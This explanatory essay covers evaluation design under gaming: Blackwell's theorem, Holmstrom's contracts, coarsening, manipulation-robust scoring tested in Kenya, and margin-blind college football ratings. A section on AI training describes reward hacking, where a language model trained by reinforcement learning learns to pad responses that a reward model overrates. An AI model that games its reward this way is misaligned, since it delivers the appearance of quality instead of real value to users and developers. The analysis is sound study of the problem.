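# When Evaluators Should Deliberately Discard Information to Avoid Rewarding Harmful Optimization

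## Why an evaluator might gain by ignoring information

An evaluator is any person or procedure that turns observations of someone's work into a score, grade, wage or decision. Evaluators can rarely observe what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as publications for scholarship, test results for learning, or a computed score for the quality of a chatbot's answer. People can game a proxy by raising it without improving what it stands for. Some remedies have the evaluator deliberately discard part of the information in the proxy. Usually this is done by coarsening, which means giving different values of the proxy the same score, so that some increases in the proxy earn no extra reward.

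Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, relays advice from a group of theoretical computer scientists that hiring committees consider at most three works produced from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. AI has made theorems easier to prove and papers easier to write, so a committee now learns less about a candidate from a long list of recent papers. Fortnow thinks the problem began before AI. He writes that as the field came to rely on metrics, students and young professors produced more papers of the smallest publishable size. Turner (2026), in *What Counts as Impact?*, takes the same view of biology, where paper counts were always a flawed proxy and generative AI has made them much worse.

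Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that if papers beyond the third do not count, a new paper is worth the effort only when it is better than the author's third best, and a paper written in a weekend with a chatbot rarely will be. The UK's national evaluation of universities and the main German and Dutch research funders already use limits of this kind. Huiberts's evidence that they work comes mostly from personal experience of a career at about one paper a year, which suggests that publishing few papers is a viable strategy but does not show that the limit picks better researchers.

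A committee limited to three papers cannot tell a candidate with three strong recent results from one with twelve. The faculty group partly makes up for this in a second guideline by asking departments to test more closely how well candidates understand the works they submit. STOC, a leading theory conference, has a related rule that limits each author to five submissions for 2027. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) raises the worry that this could hurt students whose adviser is active on many papers, though those students may not have gamed anything.

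### The case for using everything

Decision theory gives a strong reason to distrust any such limit. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used "experiment" to mean any procedure that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. He called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever actions are open to the decision-maker, every pattern of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. Blackwell's theorem, which he completed in 1953, connects this to garbling, which means processing a signal further, with or without randomness, without using the true state. A garbled signal is never more useful than the original for any decision. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, this is because someone who sees the finer signal can always throw information away and imitate someone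 who sees the coarser one, but not the other way around.

Applying probabilities from the same lecture to a hiring decision shows the size of the effect. A job candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a referee's report is favourable, mixed or unfavourable. Strong candidates get these reports with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and weak ones with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The committee gains 1 for a correct verdict, loses 2 for a wrong one and gets 0 if it defers. Its best plan is to defer on mixed reports and follow the others, which is right six times in seven when it acts and earns 0.4 on average. If a clerk relabels every mixed report as favourable or unfavourable by tossing a coin, the committee sees only two kinds of report, each right 75% of the time, and can earn at most 0.25 on average. The relabelling cannot help with any decision, though it would do no harm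 if the committee had to give a verdict every time.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) gives two of the theorem's conditions: the loss must not depend on the data, and the decision-maker must choose the best action anew after each observation. A regulator who applies a prespecified test to a drug trial doesn't meet the second condition, so more informative data can lead to worse decisions. An evaluator who must follow a crude rule may therefore have some reason to want less information, even when nobody is gaming the evaluation.

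Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, reached a parallel conclusion about pay in contract theory. He studied a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. The outcome x depends on both effort and luck, and the agent dislikes pay that varies with luck. Suppose both can also observe a second signal, y. Holmstrom proved that adding y to the contract can make both better off if and only if y carries information about effort that x does not. In symbols, y is worthless exactly when the joint density of x and y, given effort a, factors as f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a), so that effort enters only through x. Even a very noisy y has some value if it carries additional information about effort and costs nothing to collect and use.

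His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the employer can find out which component failed, the contract can pay more when the fault was outside the repairman's control. Economists came to call this result the informativeness principle. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, they regard it as the most robust finding in its field, and researchers have tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that the contracts leave out.

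The principle does allow an evaluator to ignore some information. If a householder's precautions change the chance of a burglary but not the size of the loss, the best insurance policy charges a fixed deductible and disregards the amount stolen, because that amount provides no information about the precautions. Holmstrom also noted that a contract which sorts the signal y into two classes can capture some of the signal's value and is simpler to run. Neither case gives the evaluator a reason to ignore a useful signal that is free, because the amount stolen was irrelevant and the two-class contract only makes administration easier.

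### What changes when the measured party responds

Both results assume that the process generating the signal is fixed. In the hiring example, strong candidates receive favourable reports 60% of the time, whatever the committee does with them. In Holmstrom's model, the agent chooses only how much productive effort to make and has no other way to raise y.

That assumption fails under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. An essay from the Prindle Institute gives the example of hospitals judged by their patients' survival rate. A hospital can raise its rate by refusing very sick patients, which makes care worse overall. Fortnow predicts a similar problem with the statements in which authors now disclose their use of AI. Once committees judge people by these statements, he expects authors to write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

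A lone decision-maker cannot lose from extra information, since ignoring it is always an option. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that the same holds for a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In other games, extra information can hurt a player because the other players adjust to it. Employers and workers are usually in a non-zero-sum game, since both would be better off if workers didn't spend hours gaming the evaluation. Ignoring information prevents this only if workers expect it before they do the work. The employer therefore needs commitment, the ability to keep to an announced rule even when, once the work is done, using more of the data would be more accurate.

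*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), sets out the multitask argument that he and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. A salesperson has two tasks: selling, which the employer can measure perfectly, and protecting the firm's reputation, which customer feedback measures badly. If effort on one task does not make the other harder, the employer should pay the salesperson the full value of each sale. If the tasks compete for the salesperson's time, a slightly lower commission loses very few sales, and the salesperson gives up less commission by spending time on reputation. If the salesperson divides a fixed number of hours between the tasks, reputation is essential, and nobody can measure it at all, the best commission is zero, even though sales still measure selling effort perfectly.

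A variant in the lecture is closer to gaming. Measured output is the sum of real work, e₁, and manipulation, e₂, but the employer values only e₁. If real work costs the worker e₁²/2 and manipulation costs k·e₂²/2, then at a pay rate of α per unit of measured output the worker chooses e₁ = α and e₂ = α/k. The surplus, which is the value of the real work minus the cost of both activities, is α − α²/2 − α²/(2k), and it is greatest at α = k/(1 + k). When manipulation costs as much as work (k = 1), the best rate is one half, and a rate of 1 leaves no surplus. As k falls and manipulation costs less, the best rate falls towards zero.

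Holmström cites Wells Fargo as a case where pay was tied too strongly to such a measure. Its branch managers had strong incentives to sell extra products to existing customers, and the bank measured their performance daily. As the goals tightened, some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts brought in about $2.6 million in profit. The penalties came to $185 million, and Holmström judges that the damage to the bank's reputation was far larger.

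### Padding: a worked example

Lowering pay rates weakens both gaming and honest effort. Coarsening the score can discourage gaming more selectively. For example, a worker might submit either honest work, with a true value of 10 and a score of 10, or padded work, with a true value of 8 and a score of 13. The evaluator sees only the score.

If each point earns one unit of pay, padding earns the worker 3 more units, so the worker pads unless the extra trouble outweighs that gain. When the worker pads, the evaluator pays 13 for work worth 8. Suppose instead that the evaluator pays 10 for any work that scores at least 9. Honest and padded work both pass and earn the same, so even a small drawback to padding, such as an extra hour of work or a slight distaste for it, leads the worker to choose honest work, which is worth 10 to the evaluator.

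However, the pass mark does not distinguish a worker whose honest output is worth 10 from one whose output is worth 14. It also gives the better worker no reason to reach 14. If the improvement takes effort worth 2 to that worker, pay by score would cover it and the pass mark would not. Workers just below the mark also have a stronger reason to pad. Someone whose honest work scores 7 and who can add 3 points by padding would gain 3 under pay by score, but the whole payment of 10 under the pass mark. Holmström describes a related problem among salespeople with a monthly target, who delay sales until the next month once they have met the target or can no longer reach it. Pay in proportion to sales gives them no reason to do so, which is a serious argument against thresholds wherever people can shift their results around.

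Whether the trade is worth making depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. Suppose the workers worth 10 and 14 both pad, which adds 3 points to each score and removes 2 units of value from each worker's output. Their scores are 13 and 17, so the order is still correct. An evaluator who only wants to know which worker is better has lost nothing and should keep using the full score, but one who uses the work has lost 4 units of value in total. The ranking can go wrong only when some workers pad more than others.

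The example also assumes that padding takes a little extra effort, which decides the worker's choice because the pass mark makes the two options equal in pay. If padding took less effort instead, for instance because a chatbot could produce the padded version in a minute, the worker would choose padding under the same pass mark. Coarsening only removes a reason to game, so something else has to favour good conduct among the options that now tie. Economic models often simply assume that the tie breaks this way. When Holmström has an employer pay equal rates on two competing tasks, the worker is indifferent between them, and he assumes that the worker picks the division that suits the employer best. In hiring, the closer test of understanding could help favour good conduct, since it makes shallow papers harder to defend.

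### Coarsening and its neighbours

Three other ways of blunting a signal resemble coarsening but have different effects. Compression shrinks the differences in a signal but keeps their order, as when the evaluator pays half a unit per point. It loses no information, because anyone who knows the formula can reverse it, and it reduces the incentive to pad without removing it. Holmström and Milgrom's lower commission is an example of compression.

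The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives added noise as a basic case of making a signal less informative. But if pay rises in proportion to the score, random error that averages zero doesn't change the average gain from padding. Withholding feedback about the score makes it harder for the worker to discover by trial and error what raises it. The evaluator may still use the full score, though, so a worker who discovers that padding raises it can still gain by padding.

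| Rule | Pay for honest work | Pay for padded work | Can the evaluator tell honest work worth 10 from honest work worth 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per point | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| Compression: half a unit per point | 5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Added noise averaging zero | 10 on average | 13 on average | Only roughly |
| Withheld feedback | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| Coarsening: 10 for a score of 9 or more | 10 | 10 | No |

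The noise and the pass mark are both garblings in Blackwell's sense. Both make the evaluator less accurate, but only the pass mark removes the gain from padding.

### Rewards in AI training

The same problem arises when developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. Training changes the system's policy, which for a language model is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a prompt. The training program samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Human judges are too slow to score millions of responses, so developers often use a reward model, a second model that has learned from human judgments how to score them. If the reward model overrates length, for example, training makes the responses longer. This kind of gaming is called reward hacking,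 and it requires no intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

Several training methods score responses relative to one another, which changes what compression can achieve. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If three honest responses score 10 and a padded one scores 13, the padded response ends up at about +1.73 and the honest ones at about −0.58. Halving all the scores doesn't change these results, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving. If all four responses get the same passing score, each ends up at zero and the group doesn't push the policy in any direction. The scores must be exactly equal, because if the padded response had scored 10.01 instead of 13, it would still have ended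 up at about +1.73.

A worker may find padding tiresome or shameful, but a policy has no such aversion, so developers must design the training to break ties between responses with equal scores. The most common method is a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of a reference policy, usually the model before this training. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, the final probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty.

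Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy produces honest work 90% of the time and padded work 10% of the time. Training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of padding by e³, or about 20, which raises padding's share to 69%. If the training method does not rescale scores, halving them still raises the share to 33%. With the pass mark, both responses receive the same score, so padding stays at 10%.

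That 10% comes entirely from the starting policy. The KL penalty preserves the model's existing tendencies, whether or not they produce honest work. If the reference policy had padded 90% of the time, the pass mark would have left the model padding 90% of the time. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, similarly depend on that distribution.

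## Scores that underweight what can be faked: a model and a field experiment in Kenya

Compression, such as paying half a unit per point, weakens the incentive to game. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) showed that when people differ in how much they game, giving the data less weight can also make the evaluator's judgments more accurate. But once the data are in, a larger weight would fit them better, so the evaluator has to commit to the smaller weight beforehand.

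The evaluator in this model cares only about accuracy. A search engine, for example, wants to rank websites by relevance, and a lender wants to match its terms to the borrower. Neither benefits when people game the data it uses. The evaluator therefore lowers the weight on data that can be faked in order to get better data, whereas the employer in Holmström's model lowered the pay rate to avoid paying for manipulation.

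### Natural action and gaming ability

Each person in the model has two traits. The natural action, η, is what the person would do if nothing depended on it. Gaming ability, γ, is how much the person changes that action when something does depend on it, and it can come from skill, money or willingness to cheat. For a website, η is its real relevance to a search, and γ reflects how good its owner is at search engine optimization and how much the owner cares about it.

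The evaluator sees only the data, x, and chooses an allocation, y, such as a search ranking or a scholarship, using the linear rule y = βx + β₀. The slope β is the weight on the data, and the intercept β₀ shifts every allocation by the same amount. The evaluator wants y to match η, and the loss is the average of (y − η)².

People want a higher y. Suppose that moving x away from η costs a person (x − η)²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate in general. Each extra unit of x earns β, so the person keeps inflating x until the cost of one more unit, (x − η)/(mγ), has risen to β. This gives

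x = η + mβγ.

If everyone had the same γ, everyone would inflate by the same amount and the evaluator could subtract it. Differences in γ cause the problem. Suppose m = 1 and there are two websites, one with η = 10 and γ = 2, the other with η = 9 and γ = 4. At a slope of 0.5, both show x = 11, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. At a slope of 0.25, they show 10.5 and 10, so the more relevant site has the higher x.

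Frankel and Kartik split the evaluator's loss into two parts. Write η̂(x) for the best linear estimate of η that anyone could make from x, given how people are behaving. Then

loss = average of (η̂(x) − η)² + average of (y − η̂(x))².

The first part is lost information, the error that remains even when the evaluator makes the best linear use of x. The second part is misallocation, the error added when the evaluator's rule departs from that best use. Lowering the slope makes the data less inflated, which reduces lost information but can increase misallocation.

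### A worked case

Let m = 1, let both traits have a variance of 1 and no correlation, and let the intercept absorb the averages. Then y − η equals β²γ − (1 − β)η, measured from the averages, and the loss is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving real differences too little weight. The second is the loss from rewarding gaming. It rises with the fourth power of β because a steeper slope both leads people to inflate the data more and makes that inflation count for more.

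A naive evaluator studies people before any rule exists. People have no reason to inflate x yet, so x equals η and the best slope appears to be 1. Once the evaluator adopts that slope, people inflate x in response, and the loss is 1, which is no better than treating everyone as average.

The evaluator might then collect new data and estimate the slope again. When people respond to a slope of β, the best-fitting slope is 1/(1 + β²). After a slope of 1, the best fit is 0.5. People then inflate less, so the next estimate is 0.8, and the one after that is 0.61. The estimates settle at about 0.68, where the slope in use is also the one that best fits the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point. Its loss is about 0.318, and more data would give the evaluator no reason to change the slope.

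A slope β of about 0.59, which solves 2β³ + β = 1, does even better and gives the lowest loss, about 0.289.

| Rule | Slope β | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best rule with commitment | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Full use | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At the fixed point, misallocation is zero, its lowest possible value, so a small change in the slope hardly affects it. Lost information, however, falls steadily as the slope falls. If the evaluator lowers the slope by 0.01 from the fixed point, lost information drops by about 0.0064 and misallocation rises by about 0.0004. Each further cut brings a smaller net gain, until the gain reaches zero at a slope of 0.59.

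Commitment reduces the loss by about 9% in this case, much less than the evaluator gains by re-estimating the naive rule. When the two traits are uncorrelated, the best slope is always more than 79% of the fixed-point slope, however easy the data are to manipulate. Underusing the data can also increase the loss if the evaluator overestimates gaming. If nobody gamed, a slope of 1 would be perfectly accurate, while a slope of 0.59 would have a loss of about 0.17.

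### Why the evaluator is tempted to break the rule

Suppose the evaluator announces a slope of 0.59 and people act on it. The resulting data are cleaner than a slope of 0.59 implies, and the slope that best fits them is 0.74. Switching to 0.74 at that point would cut the loss from 0.289 to 0.258, because it would remove all the misallocation while people's behaviour stayed the same.

That works only if nobody expects it. If people foresee a slope of 0.74, they inflate more, and using that slope gives the evaluator a loss of about 0.37. Re-estimating the slope from there leads back to the fixed point. The rule weakens people's incentive to game, but it also gives the evaluator a new incentive to break it, which the evaluator can do at any time because a lower slope only compresses the scores.

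Competition makes commitment harder. Suppose many colleges use the same test, each too small to affect how students prepare, and all use a slope of 0.68. If one college drops to 0.59 on its own, it still gets data inflated for 0.68, so its data become no more informative, while the added misallocation raises its loss from 0.318 to about 0.330. If all the colleges had agreed on 0.59, each could lower its own loss to 0.258 by moving to 0.74, and once they all tried this they would drift back to 0.68. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a mistake that a firm with market power, such as Google, can correct, but as a prediction of what will happen in a competitive market, where improving on it would take regulation or collusion.

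An intermediary can partly make up for the decision-maker's lack of commitment. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies a person who can distort several of their own features and who alone knows how hard each is to distort. The intermediary combines the features into one score and passes only that score to the decision-maker. The most accurate score underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others to stay right on average. The decision-maker does better with this score than with all the features.

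If the score used only one feature, the decision-maker could undo the underweighting by rescaling it. Combining several features prevents this, because the total does not show how much each one contributed. Credit scores have this structure, since a scoring company reduces a borrower's history to a single number that lenders use. Frankel and Kartik suggest that such scores should give more weight to the length of a credit history and less to the share of available credit in use, if the length is harder to manipulate.

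### Adding noise instead

An evaluator can also discourage gaming by making the result partly random when the reward jumps at a cutoff or when people dislike risk. Under a linear rule like Frankel and Kartik's, the noise doesn't change gaming and only adds its own variance to the loss.

Suppose half of the applicants are strong, with an honest score of 10, and deserve to pass, while the other half are weak, with an honest score of 8, and do not. Passing is worth 10 units. A strong applicant loses 3 units for each point of padding and a weak one loses 1.5, so strong applicants are willing to pad their scores up to 13.3 and weak ones up to 14.7. Weak applicants can reach any cutoff that strong ones can, so no cutoff gets more than half of the decisions right.

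If the chance of passing instead rises by 10 percentage points with each point of score, from zero at 4 to 100% at 14, an extra point is worth only 1 unit. That is less than the effort anyone needs to add one, so nobody pads their score. Strong applicants pass 60% of the time and weak ones 40%, so 60% of decisions are right, which is better than any cutoff achieves. But this lottery rejects 40% of the people who deserve to pass, and two people with the same score can get different results.

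Braverman and Garg (2019) argue for random decisions on similar grounds in pass-or-fail problems, where they find that randomness can improve accuracy and reduce the burden of manipulation. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2018) find benefits from noisy tests when the people tested can manipulate the test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study jobs with several tasks and show that random reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort. A worker who dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will count most has a reason to work on all of them, but this uncertainty also makes the worker bear more risk.

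### When underweighting gains nothing

Commitment adds no accuracy if everyone games equally well, because the evaluator can then infer η from x at any slope. It also adds none in the classic signalling models, where more capable people always find it easier to produce high values of x and the fixed point already sorts people perfectly. People may waste a great deal of effort in both cases, so an evaluator who cares about that waste still has a reason to lower the slope.

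The one exception is scores with a ceiling. Even when people are equally good at gaming, many may reach the top mark on a test and become indistinguishable. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model that a flatter rule helps in this case too.

The advice to underweight the score reverses when the evaluator places enough value on the ability to game it. A college may want students who are good at preparing for tests, because the same skill helps them in later courses. If the college's target gives a weight of κ to γ and 1 − κ to η, then in the worked case it should underweight the test only while κ is below about 0.38. Above that, the best slope is higher than the fixed point, because stronger incentives make the data more informative about γ. An employer who benefits directly from the output x may also want a higher slope.

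Correlation between the traits can raise the value of commitment well above the 9% in the worked case. On a sales platform, the sellers with the worst products may also be the most willing to buy fake reviews. In some cases, as that negative correlation approaches its limit, the fixed point becomes almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the best committed rule becomes almost perfect.

All of this concerns linear rules. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) consider evaluators who want to steer people towards useful effort and away from gaming. In their setting, if any reasonable rule can induce the desired effort, a linear one can too. In the model above, where the goal is accuracy, nonlinear rules can typically do better, as Frankel and Kartik (2020) note in slides for the paper, but they add that linear rules are easier to verify and to commit to.

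### The Kenyan experiment

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested the idea on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app to imitate digital lenders, which use records of a person's phone use to decide how much to lend them. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind, and borrowers had already learned to game the lenders. Bloomberg reported that one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

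Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and the apps people opened. Each week it offered participants a "challenge". In the last stage of the study, a challenge might pay up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or skilled with technology.

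Before that stage, the researchers measured how hard each behaviour was to fake. In some weeks they paid participants a fixed amount whatever they did, which showed each person's natural behaviour. In other weeks they paid a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent after 6 p.m. They assumed that moving a behaviour d units from its natural level costs c·d²/2, so a person paid b per unit moves by b/c. Comparing behaviour in the two kinds of week gives c. The responses were roughly proportional to the payments, as this assumption implies, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

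Texts were the easiest to fake. The estimated c for sending a text was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text would produce almost 30 extra texts a week. The same reward would produce about two extra outgoing calls (c = 0.48) but only about one extra incoming call (c = 1.11), because incoming calls need someone else's cooperation. Complex patterns, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were much harder to change than simple counts.

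People also differed in their ability to game the score, as the theory requires. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th. These differences were largest for the behaviours that were easiest to fake on average, so gaming would hide the most information in those behaviours.

The researchers then built two kinds of scoring rule, each using at most three behaviours. They fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a common regression method that drops weak predictors, and assumed that people would not change their phone use in response. They set the robust rule's weights by predicting how people would respond to them, as in Frankel and Kartik's model but with many behaviours. For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received.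 The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each outgoing call, deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent and dropped the payment for texts received. It also deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a behaviour somewhat harder to fake.

In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules and either kept the formula secret or disclosed it and provided a calculator showing what different behaviour would earn. People responded to disclosure. Across all challenges, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when people knew the formula, compared with 39% when they didn't, though most individual estimates were too imprecise to be significant.

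The researchers measured accuracy by the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what a person received and what they would have received if the app had known the truth. Averaged over all the challenges, the gaps were as follows.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule's error 23% larger. Switching from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one would increase error by only 9.3%. The robust rule did about 11% worse when disclosed than when secret. These figures replace the 17% and 6% in a 2023 revision of the study's earlier version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018).

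In the weeks without incentives, when people behaved naturally, the robust rules were only slightly less accurate than the standard ones, with an average error of $3.74 against $3.66. Once people knew the formula, the robust rules' error was 11% smaller than the standard rules', a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). For the income challenge alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.50), since each disclosed rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations.

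The comparison somewhat favours the robust rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the study's August 2026 appendix that they preferred challenges for which the two methods gave clearly different rules. They note that this tends to select cases where gaming matters. They also repeat the analysis without participants whom they had earlier paid for a behaviour in the rule being tested. The disclosed robust rules still have smaller errors than the disclosed standard ones ($4.11 against $4.68). However, the secret versions have larger errors than the disclosed ones in this sample ($4.41 for the robust rules and $5.12 for the standard ones), so the advantage of the robust rules looks more secure than the 23% estimate of the loss from disclosure.

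The phone data were also weak predictors. In the intelligence challenge, the ideal payment was $10 for people above the median on a reasoning test and nothing for the rest. Paying everyone $5 would have been off by $5 for each person, and the researchers expected an error of $4.97 from the standard rule even if nobody gamed it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to limit the damage from gaming than about how well a robust score can work when the data are good.

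The researchers' model of behaviour was only partly right. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rules was close to the actual $4.13. The researchers conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that encourage a lot of gaming, and that this may not require precise measurements of cost. To check how rough the measurements could be, they asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations of the income challenge, a rule based on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave, but for intelligence the guesses brought no benefit.

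A simpler remedy is to exclude the behaviours that are easiest to fake. In the researchers' simulations, this reduced gaming but also discarded useful information, and the robust rule did better by keeping those behaviours at a lower weight.

Another remedy, common in industry, is to keep the formula secret and retrain it as behaviour changes. Retraining settled at 0.68 in the worked case, but it does not always settle. In one simulation with three behaviours, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining brought the error down to about 1,500, then back up to about 4,200, and it kept alternating. The robust rule's error was about 7. With the costs measured in Kenya, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse again. A lender that had adopted a robust rule could lose its benefits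 in the same way if it retrained with a standard method, which may choose different weights from the data produced under that rule.

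## Counting wins and ignoring margins: college sports rankings and Go programs

The robust rules in the Kenyan experiment gave less weight to behaviour that people could fake. From 2002, the organisers of American college football went further and excluded an informative signal, the margin of victory, from the computer ratings that helped choose the two finalists. This is margin-blind scoring, a form of coarsening in which a 1-point win and a 45-point win earn the same credit.

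### How the Bowl Championship Series dropped margins

College football has hundreds of teams, and each plays only about a dozen games, so most pairs of teams never meet. Before 1998 the top division had no playoff, and polls of sportswriters and coaches often disagreed about the champion. That year the main conferences created the Bowl Championship Series (BCS), which combined polls, computer ratings and other measures to pick two teams for a title game.

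At first the officials had no policy on margins. In December 2000, only one of the eight computer ratings ignored them, while another, the Dunkel Index, relied on them heavily (Sports Illustrated, 2000). The rankers published very little about their methods, but coaches responded to them anyway. Tommy Bowden, then Clemson's coach, said that few coaches knew the formulas but that there was a general feeling that a bigger margin meant a higher place the following week. In July 2001, *BCS Tweaks Formula For Choosing Teams For Its Title Game* (Rosenblatt, 2001) reported changes that Bowden welcomed. The BCS had replaced the Dunkel Index and one other rating. Four of the eight ratings now ignored margins, and the other four gave almost no extra credit for very large ones.

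The next season, Oregon came second once and third three times in the four ratings that ignored margins, but sixth, seventh, seventh and eighth in the four that used them. Oregon was second in both polls but fourth in the final standings, and Nebraska went to the title game instead. In June 2002 the BCS told its rankers to remove margins completely. *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula* (Rosenblatt, 2002) reports that the purpose was to stop teams from running up the score, which means adding points after the game is safely won. Two rankers, Herman Matthews and David Rothman, left rather than change their ratings.

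### Rating three teams in two ways

Suppose team A beats team B twice, by 3 points each time. B beats team C by 21, and C beats A by 21.

Peter Wolfe, one of the BCS rankers, explains his win-only method on Wolfe Ratings' *About These Ratings*. Each team has a positive rating π, and team i's chance of beating team j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Wolfe multiplies together the chances of all the results that actually happened and chooses the ratings that make the product as large as possible. Here the product is

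(a/(a + b))² · b/(b + c) · c/(c + a).

Only the ratios between ratings matter, so c can be set to 1. The product is then greatest when a is about 1.52 and b is about 0.66, so the order is A, C, B. These ratings give A a 70% chance of beating B and a 60% chance of beating C. Over A's three games, that makes two expected wins, which matches its record.

A method that uses margins finds the ratings whose differences match the actual margins with the smallest total squared error. In the version that *Sports Ranking In Practice and In Principle* calls Massey ratings, each team has one equation. A played two games against B and one against C, and its margins add up to 3 + 3 − 21 = −15, so its equation is 3a − 2b − c = −15. B's equation is 3b − 2a − c = 15. If the ratings must add up to zero, the solution is a = −3, b = 3 and c = 0. This ranks the teams B, C, A, the reverse of the win-only order.

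The two methods also give A different incentives to keep scoring once a win over B is secure. The table shows A's rating if it wins both games against B by larger margins.

| Rating method | A beats B twice by 3 | Twice by 10 | Twice by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Full margins | −3.0 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Margins capped at 10 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With full margins, every extra point against B adds 0.2 to A's rating. Capping margins at 10 removes that gain only beyond 10 points, so A still benefits from stretching a 3-point win to 10. In *Assessing Methods for College Football Rankings*, Gill and Keating (2009) considered both this kind of truncation and censoring, which treats a very large win as a win by at least some amount.

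Milder remedies shrink large margins, for example by taking the difference between the square roots of the two scores. Wes Colley, another BCS ranker, tried a different formula of this kind and got fairly sensible results. He still chose to use only wins and losses because, as he explains on Colley Rankings, any such formula leaves the rankings partly dependent on the margin.

### What the margins were worth

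Jeff Sagarin, who had supplied ratings to the BCS since its first season, responded to the ban by publishing two ratings. ELO_CHESS, which went to the BCS, used only wins and losses, while PREDICTOR used only margins. In *Final COLLEGE FOOTBALL 2012*, Sagarin (2013) called the win-only version "politically correct" but less accurate at predicting future games.

After the last game of that season, Alabama was first in both ratings, and seven teams were in both top tens. Lower down, the ratings sometimes differed widely. Ohio State had won all twelve of its games against a fairly weak schedule and ranked 8th by wins but 23rd by margins. Oklahoma State, with eight wins and five losses, ranked 25th by wins and 10th by margins. In a game between them on neutral ground, Ohio State would have been the favourite by 9 points according to ELO_CHESS, but Oklahoma State would have been the favourite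 by almost 6 according to PREDICTOR.

Barrow, Drayer and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking rankings*, compared eight ranking methods, each in one version that used results alone and another that used score differences. They tested both versions on 56 seasons of college football, 22 of college basketball, 32 of professional basketball and 112 of major league baseball. For each season, they divided the games into 20 parts and predicted each part from the other 19. In the two college sports, the versions that used score differences were usually more predictive. In college football, least squares and a method called the random walker did significantly better than the rest, which means the gap is unlikely to be luck, though it may still be small.

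A simple model gives a rough idea of how much information a ranking might lose by ignoring margins. Suppose the margin of each game equals the true difference in strength between the teams plus luck that follows a bell curve. Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity, in this case the difference in strength. If the ranker records only who won, the share of the margin's Fisher information that remains depends on how evenly matched the teams are.

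| Favourite's chance of winning | Share of the margin's information kept by the result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 84% | 44% |
| 98% | 13% |

Twelve win-loss results between equal teams therefore carry about as much information as eight margins. Ignoring margins discards much more information in mismatches, where the likely winner was already known. But a strong team can also run up the score most easily in those games. The model assumes that no team does this, so it overstates the value of margins there.

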